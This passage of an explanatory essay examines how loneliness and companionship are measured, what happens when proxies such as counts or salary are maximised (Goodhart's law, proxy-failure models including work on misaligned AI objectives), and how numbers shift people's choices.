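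On this evidence, the short scale measures a painful feeling, while the long one combines that feeling with a judgement about whether there are people to turn to. The exact figures are uncertain, since only 352 people took part and their ratings of each other agreed only moderately. One meta-analysis found that young adults' loneliness scores had risen over recent decades, but most of its studies had used the long scale, so, as Maher and colleagues point out, the totals don't show whether young people felt lonelier or had fewer people around them.

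Neither version measures companionship directly. The UK government's *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025) defines loneliness as an unwelcome feeling of lack or loss of companionship, which arises from a mismatch between the relationships people have and the ones they want. Maria could therefore become less lonely in the new city by making friends or by gradually ceasing to want any. A contented hermit would score 3 on the short scale, and so might someone who has dinner with close friends every week. A widow with devoted friends might score 7 because she misses one person whom nobody can replace.

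The short scale also leaves little room for differences among low scorers. The older Americans averaged 3.89, close to the minimum of 3. Like the yes-or-no questions Kahneman and Deaton used for happiness, the scale can identify people who are doing badly but can't rank the rest. A low score is good evidence that someone isn't suffering from a lack of company, but much weaker evidence that they have good company.

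Iowa State University's *AARP The Magazine survey on loneliness uses scale developed by ISU professors* reports that Russell tried to keep the loneliness scale out of magazines because readers who had seen it would immediately know what a researcher was trying to measure. He also wondered how someone at home alone would react to being told that a score of 60 meant they were really lonely.

### Counting friends and contacts

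Counts avoid some of these problems, since a friend can check how often Maria went out last month. But they are poor guides to how people feel. Hughes and colleagues compared scores on the short scale with facts about the 2,182 older Americans who answered it. Married people scored 0.42 standard deviations lower on loneliness than unmarried people. Compared with couples who lived by themselves, single people scored 0.47 higher if they lived alone and 0.50 higher if they lived with children, so those living with children were no less lonely than those living alone.

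No single fact about people's circumstances explained more than 5% of the variation in loneliness, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If isolation and loneliness both followed bell curves, guessing that the more isolated of two strangers was also the lonelier would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Correcting for errors in the loneliness scores would raise the 5% only to about 7%. A bigger problem is that the survey had no question about how often people saw their friends, so the team had to use stand-ins such as volunteering and helping relatives.

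In a smaller study of 229 people in Chicago, the same team used a proper count, the Social Network Index, which the epidemiologist Lisa Berkman devised in the 1970s. It combines how many close friends and relatives people have, how many of those they see regularly, whether they have a partner, and whether they belong to a religious or other group. People with higher scores were less lonely, but again the index explained little of the variation in loneliness.

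Such an index could give Maria a misleading score. If she moved, she would lose points for no longer seeing her friends regularly. She could regain some by joining a church and a choir in the new city, even if she spoke to nobody there. The OECD's *An overview of what social connections are* separates the structure of people's connections from their function and quality. Counts mostly capture structure, so they leave out how close Maria is to her friends.

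### What counts predict about death

The best case for crude counts comes from research on mortality. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies that followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving to the end of their study.

Odds that are 50% higher are easy to misread as a 50% higher chance of survival. On average, 29% of the participants died during a study. If half of them had strong relationships and half had weak ones, 50% higher odds would mean that about 75% of the first group and about 67% of the second survived, which is still a large difference.

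How strongly companionship predicted survival depended on the measure. Whether someone lived alone predicted it least well, with a ratio of 1.19 that could have been due to chance. The ratio was 1.33 for marital status, 1.45 for network size and 1.91 for measures that combined several facts, as Berkman's index does. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues warn against using "living alone" as a stand-in for isolation, since people can live alone and have many friends.

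In 2015 Holt-Lunstad led a second meta-analysis, of loneliness, isolation and living alone. According to the review *Loneliness as health risk*, it found increases in the risk of death of 26%, 29% and 32% respectively. Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues (2025) combined 86 studies of older adults in *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*. The three analyses used somewhat different statistics, so only the general pattern is comparable.

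| | Holt-Lunstad and colleagues, 2010 | The 2015 meta-analysis | Nakou and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living alone | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Social isolation | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Loneliness | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

Loneliness has the strongest link with death in the first analysis and the weakest in the other two. The first included only eight studies of loneliness, against 52 in the last, so the last figure deserves more weight. Counting people's contacts appears to predict death at least as well as asking how they feel. One possible reason is that contacts provide practical help. Even a neighbour who isn't good company may save someone's life by noticing that the curtains are still closed at noon.

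Some of the link surely runs the other way, because ill people go out less and lose touch with friends. Holt-Lunstad and colleagues found that it was about as strong whatever people's health had been at the start, which counts against illness as the whole explanation. But nobody can randomly assign people to be friendless. Marko Elovainio and colleagues (2017), in *Contribution of risk factors to excess mortality in isolated and lonely individuals*, followed more than 460,000 British adults. After they allowed for income, smoking, depression, health and similar factors, isolated people still had a 26% higher death rate. For lonely people the difference disappeared. (Allowing for all of this may remove too much, since loneliness could shorten lives by making people depressed.)

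The same count can also be linked to different risks for different people. In Nakou's analysis, living alone was associated with a 49% higher death rate among men but only 7% among women, and the figure for women could have been due to chance. There were also signs that studies with weak results on loneliness and isolation had gone unpublished.

Counts of social contact predict death, so a doctor with five minutes has good reason to ask older patients whom they see and how often. But blood pressure also predicts death, and it doesn't measure companionship. To show that a count does, researchers would need to compare it with something closer to companionship itself, such as how much people value their time together. The counts were poor indicators of loneliness.

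### A global estimate

Governments have started to treat loneliness as a public health issue. In June 2025, a World Health Organization commission reported that one in six people worldwide had suffered from loneliness between 2014 and 2023. The report also linked loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

Estimates of this kind usually combine the share of people who are lonely, *p*, with the ratio of their death rate to everyone else's, *r*. The share of all deaths attributed to loneliness is then

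*p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))*

With *p* at one in six, Nakou's ratio of 1.14 gives 2.3% of deaths, while the 1.26 from the 2015 meta-analysis gives 4.2%, so the choice between two respectable meta-analyses nearly doubles the estimated death toll. The formula also assumes that loneliness causes the extra deaths, which Elovainio's results put in doubt. The one-in-six figure is also problematic because it pools surveys from countries where people may use the answer options differently.

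The commission seems aware that the numbers need work. According to WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death*, better measurement is one of its five areas for action, and its plans include a global Social Connection Index. The people who build that index will have to solve the problem of weights that the UN's experts left open, including how much a person's number of friends should offset how often they feel lonely.

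### Predicting who will get on

Scales and counts describe one person's situation. It is harder to tell whether a potential partner would be good company for a particular person. Dating sites have long claimed to do this with questionnaires.

Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tested the idea on 350 students at speed-dating events. Before the events, the students answered more than 100 sets of questions about their personalities, values and what they wanted in a partner. Each then had a four-minute date with every person of the opposite sex at the event and rated their desire for that person. The ratings can be split into parts:

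*desire of A for B = average + A's keenness + B's popularity + what is particular to A and B*

Suppose that the average rating is 5 out of 9, that Ana rates everyone a point higher than other people do, and that Ben gets a point more than other men do. We would then expect Ana to give Ben a 7. If she gives him a 9, the extra two points are her particular attraction to him, plus some random error. A matchmaker has to predict those two points, because Ana's tendency to rate highly and the men's general popularity don't show which men particularly appeal to her.

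The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and can detect complicated combinations of answers. The questionnaires predicted 4% to 18% of the differences in keenness and 7% to 27% of the differences in popularity. They predicted none of the particular attraction, and no combination of one person's answers with the other's helped.

This failure is striking, given how many questions the students answered. But 350 students is a small sample for finding complicated patterns, and the dates lasted only four minutes. It may be easier to predict whether two people would still enjoy each other's company years later.

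Joel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality across 43 longitudinal couples studies*, pooled data on 11,196 established couples from 29 laboratories. What people reported about the relationship itself, such as how committed their partner seemed and how much they appreciated each other, predicted up to 45% of the differences in relationship quality at the start of a study and up to 18% at the end. People's own traits, such as how anxious or depressed they were, predicted up to 21% at the start and 12% at the end. Adding both partners' traits and the partner's view of the relationship to a person's own view of it did not improve the predictions. The researchers could barely predict whether a relationship would get better or worse.

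The 45% is less impressive than it looks because it comes partly from using one description of a good relationship to predict another. People who are happy with a relationship will probably also say that their partner is committed. The finding that the partner's traits added so little is more useful. If a good match depended on the right combination of two personalities, a sample of this size should have shown some sign of it. Much of what makes two people good for each other seems more likely to develop between them after they meet.

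Stated preferences do help predict whom people like. For *A worldwide test of the predictive validity of ideal partner preference matching*, Eastwick and colleagues surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Each person said how much they wanted each of 35 traits in a partner, then rated a real partner or someone they knew on the same traits. Because nearly everyone wants a kind partner and people tend to think their own partner is kind, the researchers subtracted the average pattern before measuring the match. A match one standard deviation closer went with an evaluation 0.19 standard deviations higher, or 0.11 after allowing for how well the partner fitted what most people want. For single traits, the effect averaged 0.04.

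The ideals that people write down matter, but only slightly. Even this slight effect may be overstated, because participants rated their own partners, and people in love may see the qualities they were hoping for. In an earlier study, *Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals* (2020), Jehan Sparks and colleagues asked more than 700 people for the three qualities they most wanted in a partner. People were more attracted to those who had these qualities, but three qualities listed by a random stranger predicted their attraction about as well.

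A match score can also influence the result it is meant to predict. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid described an experiment in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*. When its formula rated two people a 30% match and the site told them so, a first message led to a real exchange 10% of the time. When the site told similar pairs that they were a 90% match, the figure was 17%. True 90% matches who saw the correct number reached 20%, and those who saw 30% reached 16%. The formula seems to have known something, but a false number did about as much good as a real match. (The company gave few statistical details, and a few messages are a long way from companionship.)

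The personal essay *A Self-Dialogue on The Value Proposition of Romantic Relationships* lists what people said they got from their relationships, including emotional support, play, a tiny high-trust community and the ability to talk about hard things. The writer imagined a relationship with everything on the list and thought it would be good, but not nearly as valuable as other people seemed to find theirs. The list may leave something out, or the writer may want different things. When asked to imagine a partner who was drawn to what they were most ashamed of, the writer responded "yuck", although the question was meant to describe something wonderful. A quality that one person counts as a benefit can be a drawback to someone else, so no general list of benefits could settle what a particular relationship is worth.

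### AI companions

Chatbots that act as friends are a useful test of these measures, because they may change how lonely people feel without adding anyone to their lives. In 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people have more reason to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI made them lonely.

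Randomised trials can separate the two explanations, but their results so far conflict. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a two-week trial with new university students. Texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness, but texting a supportive chatbot worked no better than keeping a short journal. Chatbots may relieve loneliness, but only briefly.

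If a better chatbot lowered people's loneliness scores for years, that would be good evidence that it had provided companionship in the sense of feeling heard. But companionship may also require someone who chose to be there and would miss the other person, and the scores couldn't show that, because none of the three questions covers it. On this second view, a lower score could even be misleading. A teenager whose score fell from 7 to 4 might also stop going out, because they no longer felt the discomfort that used to make them look for friends.

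In their research on mortality, Holt-Lunstad and colleagues left out studies in which the only support came from something nonhuman, such as a pet or a higher power, so their results don't show whether a chatbot's company would help anyone live longer.

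## What happens when a proxy is maximised

Counting how often people see their friends does not change their friendships. But if a health service paid clinics to raise that count, some clinics would sign patients up for coffee mornings that nobody enjoyed, and the count would become a less accurate measure of companionship. This is an example of Goodhart's law, a name that covers several different problems, only some of which make anyone worse off.

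### Where the law came from

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to hold down inflation, which they couldn't set directly, by adopting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists define that amount in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the definition that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but in *Goodhart's law* (2018) the economist Charles Goodhart recalls noticing that the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions that banks had chosen as targets.

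At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a humorous aside and based it on limited observations. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is now better known for that line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. He also thinks authorities add to the problem because they want to claim success once they have set a target, so they may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

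The American psychologist Donald Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart and independently of him, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020). Campbell warned that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test, so the scores no longer showed what the pupils knew, and the pupils had less time for other learning.

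The familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about the growth of auditing in British universities. If every student is expected to get an upper second-class degree, employers can learn less from the degree about any one student. But the students may have worked harder to get it and learned more. Strathern's wording covers only the measure, which can get worse while the good it stands for improves.

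### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Suppose Maria has taken the job, knows nobody in the new city and is looking for company.

In the *regressional* form, someone who chooses a high score also tends to choose an error that raised it. Suppose Maria joins the choir with the best online reviews out of a hundred. The choir is probably good, but its reviewers were probably also generous, so she should expect it to be less good than its reviews suggest. The central banks may have had the same problem. They picked the definition of money with the steadiest record, and part of that steadiness was probably luck, so they should have expected it to decline somewhat even if they had never tried to control anything.

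In the *extremal* form, someone pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the good. Maria remembers being happier in months with ten evenings out than in months with three, so she books thirty and is soon too tired to talk to anyone. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between these two forms to the difference between interpolation (estimating between known points) and extrapolation (estimating beyond them). The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the proxy can suddenly stop tracking the good.

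In the *causal* form, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't produce the good it stands for. Close friends text each other a lot, so Maria sends her new acquaintances ten messages a day. The count goes up but nobody becomes a closer friend, because friends text a lot as a result of being close. The count would have been useful if she had only used it to work out which acquaintances already liked her. Even someone who understands the situation perfectly can have this problem. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, then puts up so many that they slow the wind.

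In the *adversarial* form, other people learn which proxy someone relies on and exploit it. Choirs that know newcomers read reviews might offer a free drink for a five-star review. Manheim and Garrabrant also tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. The soldiers who inflated the body count in Vietnam exploited a proxy in much the same way.

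Gaming a proxy can still advance the goal behind it. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, represents the proxy and the goal as two directions with an angle between them. Effort spent entirely on the proxy advances the goal by the cosine of that angle. At 60 degrees, an hour spent purely on the proxy does half as much good as an hour spent on the goal. At 90 degrees it does nothing, and at 120 degrees it does harm. A teacher who cares only about maths results still teaches some maths, but buying drinks for a choir's reviewers doesn't improve its singing. In Braganza's simulations of people competing on a proxy, gaming settled at a level that depended on how much of the goal the proxy captured and how much people valued doing their jobs well for its own sake.

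*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional form belongs on the list, since any imperfect measure leads to some mistakes and "Goodhart" suggests an unexpected failure. This dispute is mostly about the word, but the regressional form does differ from the others. If lucky errors are the only problem, and they follow a bell curve, Maria should still choose the highest score.

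### Choosing the best of a hundred

To see how much a flawed proxy costs her, suppose that each choir's review score is the sum of how much Maria would enjoy it and an error:

*M = G + E*

Here *M* is the proxy, *G* the good and *E* the error. Suppose also that the good and the error are independent and follow the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a choir has a score of 3, how good should Maria expect it to be? Neither part is more likely than the other to account for the high score, so on average each contributes half, and the expected good is 1.5. In general,

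*expected G = M / 2*

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 because they combine two independent sources of variation. The top score is therefore about 2.51 × √2 = 3.55, and Maria's expected enjoyment is half of that, or 1.77. She could have expected 2.51 if she had known exactly how much she would enjoy each choir, and 0 if she had picked one at random.

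| Number of choirs | Top review score | Expected good of that choir | Good of the best choir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As Maria considers more choirs, the score of the one she picks overstates its quality by more, and that choir falls further short of the best one available. If she takes the reviews at face value, she will be more disappointed after a big search than after a small one, even though she ends up with a better choir. Under these assumptions, she gets about 71% of what was available, however many choirs she considers.

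The reviews also become less informative among the leading choirs. Across all choirs, the correlation between score and enjoyment is 0.71. Within the top 1% of a very large number of choirs, it falls to about 0.30, because their scores are so similar that their order depends largely on the errors. Strathern's wording fits this case exactly, but Maria is no worse off for using the reviews.

### When errors can be enormous

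That result depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. Some distributions of errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose half of Maria's options are good, with a value of 1, and half are worthless, with a value of 0. She considers only options that score above some minimum. The table shows the share of these that are good under each of three kinds of error. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential errors have an average of 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1, and the chance that one exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³.

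| Minimum score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With a minimum of 10, a good option needs an error above 9 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error above 10. If the errors are normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so practically every option that passes is good. If the errors follow the power law, an error above 9 is only (10/9)³, or about 1.37, times as likely. An extreme score is then mostly due to an extreme error, and Maria does little better than choosing at random and much worse than she would have done with a minimum of 2.

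El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved how selecting by a proxy affects a good that is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's errors are exponential, stricter selection improves the good up to a point and then makes no difference. If the errors follow a power law, the good rises, then falls back to what a random choice would give. In the power-law case, the better options among the highest-scoring ones tend to have slightly lower scores, because a worse option needs a larger error to reach the minimum score, and the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot.

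Their rule of thumb for such errors is that if the proxy and the good have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures don't apply to the choirs, whose errors were normally distributed.

If a proxy's errors depend on how good an option is, choosing the options with the highest scores can be worse than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average error is zero for every option, but the errors for the worst options have the heaviest tails. In this case, the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. Investment advertisements may be a milder example. An honest fund might promise 6% a year, while almost anyone who promises to double an investor's money every month is a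 fraud, so a saver who picks the highest promised return is likely to pick a fraud.

They also simulated 100,000 rules for recommending content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the rule has recommended. The proxy underestimated this drift, but across all the rules it still had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. The rule with the highest proxy score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best rule.

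Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes mainly by what happens to the good as selection becomes stricter. If the proxy stays informative and the good rises to its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the *benign* form the proxy stops being informative but the good still rises to its maximum, as it did with the choirs. In the *weak* form the good stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* form it falls to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scores, so the power-law case counts as strong in the 2024 paper but only as weak in the later one.)

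Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that the good and the error are independent. For normal distributions this makes little difference, and the effect stays benign as long as the good varies more than the error. They found the strong form in a case where the errors have heavy tails and the largest errors tend to fall on options with little good. In that case, lighter tails made the good fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Maria would therefore need to know which options have large errors, as well as how large the errors can get.

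Heavy-tailed errors are probably a small problem for surveys, because a life-satisfaction score between 0 and 10 cannot be wrong by more than ten points. Counts with no upper limit are riskier. A mediocre singer, for example, can buy a hundred thousand followers. Heavy-tailed errors also matter less when the true values have an even heavier tail. If a few options are vastly better than the rest and the errors are modest, an extreme score is very good evidence that an option is one of those few.

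### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

So far, Maria has chosen from a fixed list of options. Someone who can change the options may do more damage, because they can give up one thing to get more of another.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this problem for AI systems, but their model applies equally well to a person or a company. The model describes the state of the world as a list of features, such as Maria's income, her sleep and her evenings with friends. Each feature has a minimum, and increasing any of them uses up a limited budget. The proxy counts only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if maximising the proxy leads to a settled state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state.

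The proof is short. Suppose that Maria maximises her income and settles into a life with two free evenings a week, when the minimum is none. She could give up ten minutes of one evening without lowering the proxy, because free evenings don't count towards it. She could then use those ten minutes to earn a little more, so her income wasn't at its maximum after all. The same argument applies to any omitted feature that is still above its minimum. In symbols, if feature *k* is omitted and feature *j* is counted, the state

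*s′ = s − ε eₖ + δ eⱼ*

has slightly less of *k* and slightly more of *j* than *s* does (*eₖ* and *eⱼ* stand for one unit of each feature, and *ε* and *δ* are small positive amounts). It fits the budget if *δ* is small enough, and the proxy prefers it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that chooses what to show its users. The designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers count only revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero, they end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the total as the proxy was maximised, it rose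 at first, levelled off and then fell. It ended below where it started whichever pair of features the proxy counted.

The proof requires every feature to use up some of the budget. Sleep may not do so, at least for someone who gets very little of it. If Maria slept only three hours a night, she would work badly and probably earn less, so even someone who cared only about income would protect some sleep. Time with friends is less protected in this way, since loneliness may not make an accountant's work less accurate.

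Letting an omitted feature fall to its minimum isn't always bad, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. The feature may matter so little that giving it up is worth it. Showing that maximising a proxy does harm therefore also requires a claim about what is valuable.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth illustrates this with a world that contains only happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*. Its value is *x + y*, neither can go below zero, and resources are limited:

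*2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20*

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before, and so does each extra unit of beauty. The best state has equal amounts of both, log₂ 10 (about 3.32) each, for a total of about 6.64.

Suppose that happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) are limited by 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and that people maximise happiness alone because nobody can measure beauty. They end with no beauty, and since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 19 for happiness, which reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25. Whether they are better off depends on where they started. The total of happiness and beauty rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both started at 2, but falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3.

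The fall comes late if people starting from (3, 3) give up beauty only when they have to:

| Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first they use spare resources, and the total nearly reaches its maximum. At *x* = 4 they are still no worse off than when they began. They then give up two units of beauty for the last quarter of a unit of happiness. Someone who watched only the happiness column would see steady improvement throughout.

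Neth measures the damage in two ways. The *ideal* loss is the best possible value minus the value that the proxy leads to, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Discovering and maximising the true value would be worthwhile if the effort of doing so reduced value by less than that. The *actual* loss is the value of doing nothing minus the value that the proxy leads to. It is 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3). For those who start at (2, 2) it is −0.25, so they gain.

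### When the harm is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to state in general when maximising a proxy does harm, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, if the minimums are ignored, the states within the budget that reach any given level of value form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. The condition fails if value is *x + 2y* and the budget is *x + y ≤ 5*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. A unit of beauty uses as much of the budget as a unit of happiness but is worth twice as much, so people can keep gaining by trading happiness for beauty. In this case, a proxy that counted only beauty would do no harm.

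"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that Compactness holds exactly when omitting a feature from a proxy can lower value without limit. For any such proxy and any level of value, maximising the proxy eventually pushes value down to that level or lower, provided that an omitted feature's minimum is low enough.

Neth objects that Compactness is too weak, because the harm depends on that proviso. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet people who start with happiness and beauty both at 2 end up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero.

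The condition is also too strong, since it rules out any account of value that puts a limit on how bad things can get. If we replace *x + y* with 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*))), which always lies between 0 and 1, Compactness fails, even though the new formula ranks every state in the same order and people who maximise happiness still end up in the same corner without any beauty. This objection seems decisive, because renumbering the states in the same order can't change whether anyone ended up worse off.

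Neth proposes two conditions that don't depend on the numbering:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every attainable state where value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. This condition makes sense as long as people know which states are best. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance requires a ranking of states, but the ranking can have gaps and doesn't need a unit. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever people start, since the best state contains 3.32 of beauty. Actual Balance holds if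 they start at (3, 3) but not if they start at (2, 2).

Both conditions are clear improvements. But given Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the conclusion follows quickly from Actual Balance, so the main difficulty is showing that Actual Balance holds in a particular case. It holds for Maria if she prefers her present life to any life within her reach that has no friends in it. Many people would share that preference. It probably fails for a hospital that counts the patients it saves but ignores the paintings in its corridors.

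Under Actual Balance, anyone who maximises a fixed narrow account of value for long enough ends up worse off than if they had done nothing. This sharpens Neth's dilemma about broad and narrow accounts. Neth uses the result to explain why value capture is often bad, and to argue that cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, are often self-defeating in the long run as ways of making decisions. Changing the proxy or stopping in time may prevent the loss.

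The criticism seems too broad for much of cost-benefit analysis. An official who uses it to choose among ten road schemes is in the same position as Maria with her hundred choirs, where a flawed proxy usually helps, even if the results are disappointing. The criticism fits better when a government reorganises everything it controls, year after year, to raise GDP.

The model also has limits, most of which Neth points out. It leaves out uncertainty and rivals who game the proxy. To add uncertainty, Neth sketches a version that replaces each feature with its expected value, but that version can't represent someone who cares about how features go together, as Maria does when she fears losing her job and her friends in the same year.

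The theorem mainly covers proxies that omit features. An unweighted list of pros and cons may omit nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It applies to salary as a proxy for happiness because the proof requires only that the proxy rises with the features it counts. Someone who maximises salary will therefore sacrifice whatever salary leaves out.

Finally, the results describe where maximising a proxy eventually leads, not how quickly it gets there. Bosses, landlords, friends and employment law all limit how much of her life Maria can convert into income, so she could pursue a higher salary for forty years without giving up all her evenings.

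## How a number changes the aims of those who use it

In the models of proxy failure, Maria's values are fixed. She wants good company but chooses the wrong choir because the proxy is flawed. But people who use a number every day may come to want something different, even if the number is fairly accurate and nobody cheats. Psychologists have good evidence that numbers shift people's attention within a single choice. They have weaker evidence that counting an activity makes it less enjoyable, and the evidence for lasting changes in what people value comes mainly from case studies.

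### When only one side has a number

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people to choose between a three-star hotel at $100 a night and a five-star hotel at $400. Of the half who saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, 33% chose the expensive hotel. Of the rest, who saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 52% did.

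Linda Chang and her colleagues ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. They report that in 20 of them, people favoured whichever option was better on the attribute shown as a number, a tendency they call *quantification fixation*. The other experiment tested a possible explanation for it.

In the most informative experiment, 2,000 people were asked which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% versus 80%) but less likely to stay (70% versus 90%). Some participants saw these chances as percentages, and others saw phrases such as "almost certain", with a key that gave the percentage for each.

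| How the chances appeared | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only staying as a number | 21.8% |

People who saw everything in numbers chose much like people who saw everything in words. Numbers distorted the choice only when one attribute had a number and the other didn't. Maria's choice has this form because she can count her pay in dollars but not her friendships.

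Chang and colleagues think numbers have this effect partly because they are easy to compare. When the team replaced scores such as 75/100 with awkward equivalents such as 51/68, the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. In a sample of 602 American adults, the effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but their skill with numbers made no clear difference.

Showing an attribute as a number seems to change what people choose without changing what they say is important. To test whether people take a number as a sign that the attribute matters, the team asked people choosing a restaurant whether cost or travel time was more important. About three-quarters said cost, whichever of the two appeared as a number.

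The effect persisted when money was at stake. In one experiment, people hired a worker and earned a bonus based on how well that worker did in a trivia quiz. They saw each candidate's scores on a maths game and an angle-judging game, and the maths score was the better predictor of quiz performance. When only the angle score was given as a number, people relied on it more and earned 6% less, or about two cents. These were all quick decisions. Someone who thinks about a move for weeks may correct the bias, or may strengthen it by rereading the same figures every evening. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bias could even reverse where people find numbers distasteful, as they might when choosing a romantic partner.

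### Working for points

People can also become attached to a number they earn. In *Medium maximization*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when people work for a *medium*, such as points or money, that has no value in itself but can be traded for something they want.

AcaWiki's summary of the paper *Medium maximization* describes an experiment in which students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. For other students, the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100, and 50 to 99 points bought the vanilla while 100 bought the pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same, but more than half of these students chose the longer task.

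Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, since 100 looks better than 60 whatever the points can be exchanged for. The students may have had a better reason: they may have taken the higher number of points as a sign of quality, because in most shops a reward that requires more points is worth more. But even then, the points led them to do more work for a flavour that most people would have turned down if no points had been involved.

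The paper also describes an illusion of linearity, in which the medium grows steadily with effort while the benefit grows more and more slowly. Salary can work like this. Judging by the phone data on income and happiness, the same $15,000 raise corresponds to only about a third as much extra happiness on a household income of $200,000 as on Maria's $60,000.

### Counting something enjoyable

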